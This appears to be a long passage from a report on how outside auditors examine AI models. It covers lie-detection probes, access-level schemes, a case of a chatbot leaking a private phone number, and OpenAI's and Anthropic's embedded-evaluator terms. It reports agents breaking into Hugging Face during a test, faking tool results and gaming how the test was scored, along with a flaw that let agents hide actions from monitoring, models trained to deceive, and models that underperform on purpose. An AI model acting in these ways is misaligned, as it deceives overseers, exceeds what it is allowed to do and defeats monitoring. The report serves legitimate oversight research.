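Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results from probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. They had far more training material, 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, and their most closely tested probe combined information from several layers and many tokens. They also set a task in which two models deny having a certain hidden goal and one of them is telling the truth. With the chain of thought removed, the conversations look the same, so only information from inside the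 model can separate the lie from the honest answer.

The probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on five of the eight models, and its lowest was 0.63. The researchers also tried a much simpler method, asking each model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "No" and "Yes". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. For this task, an auditor with grey-box access could have done roughly as well as one with access to activations.

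Auditors with deeper access can also miss deception if they test a model in the wrong situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. When the system prompt said that the user was a business customer, the probe, which reads the model's activations, caught 94% of the false denials, with false alarms on 2% of honest answers. When the prompt said that the user was a free customer, the probe caught only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model did not "believe" it had the goal when dealing with free customers.

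### Trading access for queries

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor who can't get more access can compensate in another way, which earlier studies had left open. Cen and Alur had already argued that auditors should justify each step beyond queries, and the new experiments give some idea of how much each step helps.

They varied three resources together:

- access, from the model's answer alone, to probabilities or scores, to hidden layers (the successive stages of the model's calculation), starting with the one nearest the output
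- data, meaning the number of queries or example conversations the auditor has, not the data that trained the model
- compute, measured by the size of the small neural network that does the auditing

For each combination, they trained the auditing network on cases where they knew the answer, then tested it on new cases. They repeated this 64 times to account for chance. They then drew contour lines through combinations with equal scores to see how much of one resource would replace another. They did this for three tasks.

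**Measuring a fairness gap.** The auditor estimates how differently a model treats two groups:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on made-up data, with gaps of different sizes, and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. For all but the smaller auditing networks, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

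If a model approves or rejects applicants and the auditor tests two from each group, each group's measured approval rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The auditor needs to test more applicants, even if they know how the model reached each of the four decisions. This supports O'Neil's view that an audit for discrimination should look at outcomes.

**Detecting falsified responses.** Suppose an auditor asks how a hiring tool rates applicant A. The tool would reject A, but the developer reports the tool's result for B, a similar applicant whom the tool accepts about as confidently as it rejects A. The auditor has to detect the switch. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers and falsified half the responses.

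With only the reported answer, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or however large a network the auditor had, because an auditor who doesn't know the model can't tell whether an "accept" is A's real result. Access to the score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05. With full access, the AUROC averaged about 0.69, although this includes cases where the auditor had very little data or a tiny network. More queries also helped, but only up to about 100 per model.

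Internals help because the auditor knows applicant A's details but receives activations that the model computed for applicant B. The layer nearest the input probably retains the most information about the applicant, so the mismatch shows up there. In this experiment, though, the developer falsified the answer by passing on B's real activations. A more determined developer could also invent activations. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing an answer but did not test it.

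**Detecting lies.** For the third task, they used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A user asks whether a statement is true, and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The auditor sees the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The averages for the four models were as follows, with one value worked out from the reported gain:

| Example conversations | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
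|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Having 30 times as many conversations almost made up for an auditor's lack of access to hidden layers. Nearly all the benefit of internal access came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A network 25 times as large added at most 0.035. A company could therefore give this kind of auditor most of the benefit of full access by sharing only the layer closest to the output. The benefit varied a good deal between models, however. Full access improved on the reply text by 0.21 for Mistral's model but by only 0.08 for Google's Gemma.

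The comparison may understate how much an auditor can learn from text. The auditing network received each question and reply as a compressed count of its tokens, and it had no general knowledge to check the statements against. A language model that knew the facts could have spotted many of the false answers by reading them. Goyal and colleagues accept that their scores are lower bounds, since a better method might do more with the same resources.

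### New kinds of lie

Goyal and colleagues also tested their lie detectors on three kinds of lie that the detectors had not been trained on. In one, a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. In the third, it said the opposite of what it normally said about itself.

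With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds. It was close to chance for models that chose a different answer. More examples of the original kind usually made performance on the new kinds slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too. The detectors had probably learned, in part, to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, which a model that lies for another reason would not show.

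*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that deception varied so much between test sets that building a universal probe would be very difficult. Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success detecting unfamiliar lies, perhaps because their training examples came from many kinds of conversation instead of one. This explanation is only a guess, since the two studies used different models and probes. If it is right, an auditor would gain more from varied examples than from thousands of similar ones.

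Either way, someone has to supply examples of known lies. Researchers can produce them by instructing a model to deceive. An auditor looking for a deception nobody has seen before has no such examples, and a score of 0.98 on instructed lies is weak evidence that the auditor would catch it.

### Artificial flaws and missing training data

Most of these experiments used models that researchers had built or altered for the purpose. This can make an audit unrealistically easy, because narrow training on one behaviour can leave an obvious trace in a model's activations. In an early draft by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box methods worked unrealistically well on a model with a secret word. The advantage shrank after they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation during training. A flaw that developed gradually over a company's whole training process might be harder to find.

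The bias can also run the other way. Taylor and colleagues' models had learned to underperform directly, without reasoning about it, so auditors could not catch them by reading a chain of thought. If a model instead reasoned about why it should underperform, its chain of thought might reveal this. The classifiers in Goyal and colleagues' first two tasks took just five numbers as input, so the results explain why outputs suffice for one task and not another, but they don't show how many queries a regulator should require for a frontier model.

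The larger gap concerns training data. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to it, and they list it and the weights as extensions for future work. Taylor and colleagues deliberately withheld it from their auditors. Marks and colleagues provided it in their game, but together with the weights.

A better test would give some teams the weights, some a tool for searching the training data, and others both. It would need several teams in each group, since one talented team could otherwise decide the result. The researchers would also need to plant the flaw in more than one way, because a search could find documents that describe a hidden behaviour but would probably miss a preference that the model had learned from lists of numbers that another model generated.

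## Which access each diagnosis needs

The auditing experiments tested whether auditors could find a flaw they knew nothing about. Often, though, the failure is already known and an investigator has to find its cause. The investigator wants the least access that would identify the cause, because a company is more likely to agree to a small request.

Three schemes list the kinds of access a company could give. They serve other purposes, mainly planning research and evaluating models before release, but together they cover most of what an investigator would need.

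### Five categories of access

Bucknall and Trager sorted access to language models into five categories in 2023:

| Category | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts automatically, see the probabilities of output tokens, change how the software picks tokens |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on examples, by reinforcement learning or towards a goal the researcher defines |
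| Inspecting | View the weights, activations or gradients |
| Modifying | Change weights or activations, for instance by switching off part of the model to see what happens |
| Meta | Examine the training data, earlier versions of the model, related models, or information about its design and training |

A researcher may have one category of access without the others. For example, a company could let researchers switch off part of a model without showing them the numerical values inside it.

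For training data alone, the "Meta" category ranges from a few facts about the dataset to unrestricted access. As a middle option, Bucknall and Trager suggest allowing a limited number of queries to check whether a given string of text is in the data. The category also includes training snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. The scheme describes access to models, so it has no category for filters or logs of what a product did.

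In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) later separated three decisions: which parts of a model to share, what people may do with them, and who may have access. They thought the phrase "spectrum of access" could mislead because it suggests that a model's uses grow steadily with access, and in the same way in every field.

### Levels for evaluators

Charnock and colleagues wrote for outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed, then combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

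| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, earlier checkpoints, a version without refusals, chain of thought, a switch for the filters | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a custom goal, full access to the filters |
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources, included topics with harmful uses, subjects of the safety training | Nothing | A detailed breakdown of the contents, and how the company selected them |
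| Product settings | System prompt, the model's tools and permissions | Tool configurations, sampling settings | Design of the software around the model |
| Safeguards | A list of them, the filters' design and measured performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |

AL1 is already well beyond an ordinary account, although checkpoints and a filter switch still count as black-box access.

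AL2 requires no more disclosure about training data than AL1, because Charnock and colleagues based AL2 on the best existing practice and no company appeared to have disclosed more. OpenAI and Anthropic had gone further with filters, giving the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers and details such as classifier scores. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within reach for leading companies. AL3 is more experimental, and they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

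### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues ask how far anyone can rely on an audit's conclusion, and they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Main access | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of the model, token scores, chain of thought, a switch for the filters | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
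| AAL-2, moderate | Some internals, removal of any safeguard, samples of training and testing logs, subsets of the training data, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Weights, training data, detailed logs, authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

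The levels also differ in how much the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, while an AAL-4 audit should remain reliable even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

A separate table lists more than 30 types of access, from token probabilities to board minutes and users' complaints. In practice, outsiders had very little of this access. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators "rarely — if ever" received training data, model internals or even basic documentation on training and deployment.

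The meanings of these labels vary, which can confuse a request for access. Brundage and colleagues list training data under outside-the-box access in one table but under white-box access in their glossary. They also count fine-tuning as outside-the-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. An investigator who needs to search the training data should therefore ask for that specifically, because "white-box access" may not include it.

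### A private phone number

In March 2026, a stranger contacted Daniel Abraham, an Israeli software engineer, on WhatsApp and asked for help with an account at Paybox, a payment app. Abraham doesn't work for Paybox. The stranger sent him a screenshot in which Google's Gemini gave Abraham's private number as Paybox's customer support. Paybox doesn't offer support through WhatsApp.

*Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, the Slovenian version of an MIT Technology Review article by Guo, reports that when chatbots revealed private phone numbers, experts thought the most likely cause was personal data in the training material. They found the exact mechanism harder to establish.

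The number could have come from:

- text the model saw in pretraining
- an example in post-training
- a web page that a search tool found during the conversation
- the system prompt
- nowhere, because the model made it up

A filter might have stopped the answer, whatever its source, but evidently didn't. An investigator who wants to know why needs different evidence from that used to identify the source.

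### Did the model make it up?

A phone number that a model makes up can easily belong to a real person. If a country has 100 million possible mobile numbers and 10 million are in use, a made-up number in the right format has a one in ten chance of being someone's. So the fact that a number is in use is hardly any evidence that it was in the model's training data.

It's much stronger evidence if someone asks for a named person's number and gets the right one, because a random guess would succeed once in 100 million attempts. Chance is not a serious explanation for the case Guo mentions, in which a doctoral student at the University of Washington got a colleague's private number from Gemini.

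Two companies' systems are also unlikely to give out the same number by chance. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no*, describes a man called Fernando who received at least eight calls or messages from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies between August and October. Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his number by mistake. The two systems probably had a common source, such as a web page, but they could have been trained on it or found it by searching.

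An investigator with an ordinary account can start by asking the same question in many new conversations. If the number appears in 60 of 200 answers, its first appearance was not a fluke. If it appears in none of the 200, the true rate is probably below 1.5%.

Abraham asked Gemini once how to contact Paybox, and it gave him another person's WhatsApp contact. When Guo asked, it gave a credit card company's number. Getting three different numbers in three requests could mean that the model was making them up, or that a search tool returned different pages each time. The last number doesn't look random, because the credit card company works with Paybox.

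A model that repeats the same number may still have invented it, because it may favour one made-up number over others. Token probabilities help distinguish guessing from recall. If the model is guessing eight digits with no search tool, each might get a probability of about 10%, giving the whole number a probability of 0.1<sup>8</sup>, or one in 100 million. If it has learned the number well, each digit might get 95%, giving the whole number 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 66%. Real cases can fall between these, and some models combine several digits in one token, but a large difference would show up in a single request.

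### Did the number come from the prompt or a web search?

ChatGPT gave Gizmodo journalist Matt Novak his old phone number and address. It had found them in a PDF of a 2016 request to the US Federal Trade Commission, according to Ferra.ru's *ChatGPT выдал журналисту его адрес и телефон* (2026).

A retrieval trace, which records the search tool's queries and the text it returned, would confirm a case like this. If the number is in the returned text, the investigator has found a source. The model might also have learned the number in training, so the investigator should ask again with the search tool off. If the number still appears, removing the page from the search results won't solve the problem.

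Other chatbots withheld Novak's number. Tech Times' *AI Chatbots Can Leak Your Personal Contact Including Phone Numbers, Sensitive Data* (2026) describes what appears to be the same test, though it credits MIT Technology Review. It reports that Grok refused even after repeated requests and that Claude cited privacy concerns. Neither refusal shows whether the model had learned the number. To find out, an investigator would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which AL1 includes.

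To check the system prompt, someone has to read the version in use at the time, since a prompt from June would be little help in explaining an answer from March. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes in prompts, filters, search sources or other settings that make an audit out of date even though the model is the same.

The most useful single record would be the complete input the model had when it wrote the answer, including the system prompt, earlier messages, any retrieved pages and any information the product had saved about the user. If the number is in the input, the model could have copied it. Otherwise, the model either learned the number in training or made it up. This one record therefore divides the five possible sources into two groups, and the investigator doesn't need to know anything about the weights.

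Without that record, an outsider can ask the same question through the API with no search tool and no system prompt. This is a weaker test, because the API and the app can differ and the model may have changed since March.

### Pretraining or post-training?

If the complete input did not contain the number, the investigator can next measure how likely an earlier checkpoint, ideally one saved at the end of pretraining, is to continue "Paybox customer support:" with Abraham's number. If the probability is already high, the model learned the number in pretraining.

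A low probability is harder to interpret. The number might have come from a post-training example, or post-training might have brought out something the model had already memorised. The checkpoint is therefore more useful for confirming pretraining as the source than for ruling it out. The investigator needs token probabilities as well as the checkpoint, so AL1 is not quite enough. With AL1 alone, the investigator could ask the checkpoint the question many times and count the answers, but this takes longer and could miss a weak memory.

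A search of the training data would look for the number directly. It would have to cover several formats, with and without the country code, spaces and hyphens, and include the post-training data, which a company may store separately. It would still miss a number that appeared only in a photograph of a shop window.

Besides a count of matches, the investigator needs a few words from either side of each match to see whether the digits are a phone number and whether the text mentions Paybox. A match might be a coincidence, such as part of a product code. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit strings, so a collection of 10 billion random ones would include any given string about once by chance.

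If the search finds Abraham's number on a page about Paybox, that page is the likely source, though the model may have learned the number from another copy. If the company also recorded when the model trained on the page, the investigator could compare checkpoints from just before and just after. A sudden rise in the probability the model assigns to the number would be good evidence that it learned the number from that page.

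Invention is the hardest explanation to prove, because the investigator has to exclude the others. The number should be missing from the complete input and from all the training data, and the model should give the digits low probabilities. After ten minutes of repeated questions, an ordinary user can suspect that the model made the number up, but confirming it could take nearly every kind of access on the list.

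The company may not need that proof before it acts. For example, it could check every support number against the business's own website before showing it to a user, which would catch a wrong number from any of the five sources.

### Why didn't a filter stop it?

Asking how to contact Paybox is harmless, so there is no reason for an input filter to block the request. Filtering the output is harder because a private mobile number and a support line can look exactly alike.

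With AL1, the investigator can ask the question 200 times with the filters off and 200 times with them on. If the number appears 60 times without filters and 58 times with them, the filters have almost no effect on it. If it appears only six times with them, they stop about nine in ten such answers, and the user happened to get one of the rest. Switching off one filter at a time would show which ones block the number.

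The experiment measures how the filters behave on the day of the test. To find out what they did in March, the investigator needs the log of the original conversation, with each filter's version, score, threshold and action. The investigator could then tell whether the output filter was missing, too lenient or set only to report, or whether the software rewrote the answer but left the number in.

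This log would be hard to obtain because the conversation belongs to the stranger who asked Gemini for help, and Abraham has only a screenshot. The company would probably want the stranger's consent before showing anyone else the conversation, although it could disclose the filters' decisions on the one answer without the rest. The company also keeps the log, so an auditor working at AAL-1 would be relying on the company's account of what the log contains.

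### The least access for each question

| Question | What would settle it | Least access | Level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the answer a one-off? | The same question in many new conversations | An ordinary account | Below AL1 |
| Did a web search supply the number? | The text that the search returned | The retrieval trace for that conversation | None |
| Was it in the system prompt? | The prompt in use at the time | The system prompt | AL1 |
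| Does the model know the number by itself? | Its probability with no search tool or system prompt | Token probabilities | AL2 |
| Did the model learn it before post-training? | Its probability in an earlier checkpoint | A checkpoint and token probabilities | AL2 |
| Which document contained it? | Matches with a few words of context | A search of the pretraining and post-training data | None |
| Do the filters usually stop it? | Repeated requests with filters on and off | Queries and a filter switch | AL1 |
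| What did the filters do that day? | Their scores and actions on that answer | The filter log for that conversation | None |
| Why did a filter pass it? | Tests of the filter alone on similar answers | The filter and its threshold | AL3 |

An investigator wouldn't have to check every row of the table. If the retrieval trace contains the number, the company can deal with the retrieved page first and the training data later. Someone who only wants the calls to stop may not need to know the source.

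A higher level of access also doesn't always answer the questions that a lower level can. An auditor with only the model's weights can measure how strongly the model connects Abraham's number with Paybox, but can't tell whether a search returned the number in March or whether an output filter scored the answer. An auditor with only the records of the stranger's conversation can look up both, but can't tell whether the model would give the same number without the search tool.

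Other failures require other combinations of access. If a chatbot refuses to say which cleaning products are dangerous together, the investigator may need only the filter log. To explain a suspiciously high test score, the investigator needs to search the training data. If a score is suspiciously low, the investigator may need to fine-tune the model. In one auditing game, fine-tuning exposed a model that was underperforming on purpose.

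Charnock and colleagues also say that different kinds of access don't appear to be substitutes. A backdoor may be very hard to detect without white-box access, even for an evaluator who has the full dataset. They do allow that some access can partly make up for other limits. For example, token probabilities can help when an evaluation is short, because the evaluator needs fewer samples to get a precise result.

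### What the schemes leave out

All three schemes are vague about filter logs. Charnock and colleagues come closest to specifying them, since AL2 includes the filters' responses to prompts and answers. An evaluator could use these to see how the filters treat the evaluator's own tests, but not how they treated another user's conversation months earlier. Brundage and colleagues list "system logs", defined broadly enough to include filter decisions, but don't say that the logs should record them for each request. The logs they name at AAL-2 are samples from training and testing, which would not contain Abraham's case either.

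The proposed access schemes are inconsistent about letting researchers search the training data. Bucknall and Trager suggested limited queries in 2023. Charnock and colleagues include "controlled querying of datasets" in their list of the fullest disclosures a company could make, but their table for AL3 lists a detailed breakdown of the data instead. Such a breakdown might show that 2% of the text came from business directories, but not whether one of them listed Abraham's number.

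Brundage and colleagues offer subsets of the training data at AAL-2, but a small random subset would probably miss a phone number that appeared on only one page. At AAL-3 they offer the training data itself, but in an engagement that lasts years and costs millions. Their table of access types mentions only summaries of the data. They also don't ask for a search tool, and without an index, an auditor would have trouble finding a single phone number among trillions of tokens in a few weeks.

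A company can still grant the access despite these gaps. Both papers say access should fit the purpose, and Charnock and colleagues describe their list as a menu to choose from. But a company that promised all of AL3 could refuse to search for the number or show the log without breaking its promise.

Two more specific entries would cover most of what the phone number case needs. One is a record of a single request, with the complete input and every filter's decision. The other is a text search of all the training data that returns the number of matches and a few words around each.

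The search would need limits, since anyone who could enter a phone number and read the surrounding words could find out whose number it was. The company could accept queries only from the number's owner, or have its own staff run searches under an auditor's supervision.

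## Who grants access, and on what terms

An investigator who wants a filter log or a search of the training data needs permission, and in 2026 that permission nearly always had to come from the company under investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised outsiders much deeper access that year. The terms they then agreed to are the best evidence so far on whether an evaluator can have deep access and stay independent.

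The best-documented case followed an attack in July, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two from METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit with similar concerns.

### Six days inside OpenAI

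METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. On 29 July, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to hide what they did. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such incidents. OpenAI asked for the other, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident.

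The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited it back twice. It spent six days there in total, the last on 16 August. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free API credits.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, with full chains of thought, and a copy of an unauthorised message board where the agents had been writing to each other. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model involved, an internal research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the attack, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request data and wait to receive it.

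The first batch of about 285 transcripts was a poor sample. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in, so they showed little about agents that had used the board for other things. The investigators pointed this out, and on their last visit they got 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for any agent that had used the board.

The team then checked the new set against the board by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Other auditors could use this method whenever a company chooses the data, provided they have a second record to compare it with. Here both records came from OpenAI, and the team had to trust that OpenAI had not altered either. The team saw no sign of redaction in the transcripts.

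The extra visits also let the team correct a mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word all over the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the last visit they learned that it was an agent's name. The two days first planned would probably not have been enough to find this out.

With this access, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test was scored. They also found that at least 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, always in small experiments.

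### What the investigators could not establish

The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to work with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the agents took instructions from strangers on a message board. Checking this would require the post-training data, which was also out of scope. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the research model as well. The team could therefore describe the agents' behaviour in detail but could say little about its cause.

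Filters were also mostly out of scope. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the test, and the team had not agreed to assess whether they would have prevented the attack. The team thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents missed a large amount of data in one case and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets in another. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on Sol, so the team couldn't rule out that its reports were deliberately false. Sol's cyber filter also hindered the analysis until OpenAI provided access without it.

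OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They were allowed to say whether redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that none had, except where noted in the report.

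They admitted in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting it. They stood by their conclusions. Outside readers can see marked redactions, but they can't tell whether an author has softened the wording.

### Deeper access and tighter control

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a separate project at OpenAI that summer, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

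The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. This is good evidence that deep access is useful, since an ordinary customer could not have examined an internal monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

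The public learned much less about this review than about the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

Companies have imposed strict terms even when granting shallower access. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. It could use a "railfree" version of the model and read the raw chain of thought, and it received updated answers to a questionnaire, but it had no access to OpenAI's offices. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post reporting the results.

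### The embedded evaluator programmes

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September by promising evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that the evaluators would have employee-like access. But Reuters reported in October that Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would publish its findings. Until those terms are settled, it is unclear whether Faculty can search Anthropic's training data or read its filter logs.

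Faculty's independence is also open to question, because its parent company, Accenture, makes money by helping clients adopt the Anthropic models that Faculty will assess. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership with Accenture that included a joint business group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address this conflict.

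OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce studies and evaluates AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes much of the description of what each assessor will receive.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it receives | Time and publication |
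|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, researchers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from relevant checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, records from the monitors that look for misbehaviour | METR sets its priorities within that one run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement |
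| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, data on model behaviour, safety documents, researchers | Six weeks on site; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through the models' internals | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

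Apollo Research confirms its numbers and dates in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce confirms its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six weeks with about eight more weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

OpenAI has promised at least one outside group some training data, which the leading developers did not offer researchers in 2024. The promise covers "relevant" data, a term that leaves a lot to negotiate. Apollo wants to know whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers. A selection of post-training examples might answer that, but it would not let anyone search ten trillion tokens for dangerous instructions or a person's phone number.

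METR's monitoring records are the closest thing in the programme to a filter log. They cover what OpenAI's monitors detected during one training run. An investigator could use them to identify misbehaviour the monitors had missed, but could not use them to find out why ChatGPT gave a customer a stock apology.

It is less clear who will get source code. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI listing it among the resources assessors receive "based on what each evaluation needs", but the separate descriptions of what Apollo, METR and Transluce will get don't mention it.

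### Is this employee-like access?

OpenAI employees can read the company's Slack, the messaging system where they discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in a report carried by WXPR that none of the four assessors can read it. She also said that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

Apollo can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

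METR had described the access it wanted in an October proposal for assessing the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote that independent experimenters should ideally get about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee who works on similar questions. That would cover the code used for training and the simulated environments in which a company tests its models. In a footnote to its November announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than this proposal, which covers misalignment broadly rather than one training run.

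METR's definition is reasonable. It wouldn't require OpenAI to show an assessor everything, since few employees see everything, and it bases the access required on the question under study. By that standard, the largest shortfall may be in what assessors are allowed to ask. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

Still, the new terms are better than the summer's in some ways. Apollo will have six people for four months, compared with three people for six days in the summer, and it will see evidence from training, which the Hugging Face investigators had agreed not to examine. Apollo's four months run into 2027, so it will be some time before anyone can judge how useful the access was.

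### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators, and that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the team. A company that dislikes a report can choose someone else next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

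Evaluators that refuse payment from AI companies can still have conflicts of interest. METR takes no fees from these companies, but according to NPR, it has disclosed that the free computing power and access to unreleased models they provide give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

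Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. The blogger thezvi compares this to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not an independent check on the company.

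### The dispute over publication

In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of the talks.

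Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, although it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can say whether it made major redactions. But a contract that Reuters saw, of a kind the companies already use, could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without consent.

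These statements conflict less than they seem to, because a company that has no say over an evaluator's conclusions can still remove the evidence for them if it decides what counts as confidential. One person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as a trade secret can be the same information readers need to judge a risk. For example, OpenAI redacted how it trained its research model.

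More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter in which evaluators set out their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Apollo's agreement partly achieves this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect what readers can conclude. Apollo can't publish information it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo may say so. Readers will at least know that something is missing, a guarantee that readers of the summary of the summer's monitoring review did not have.

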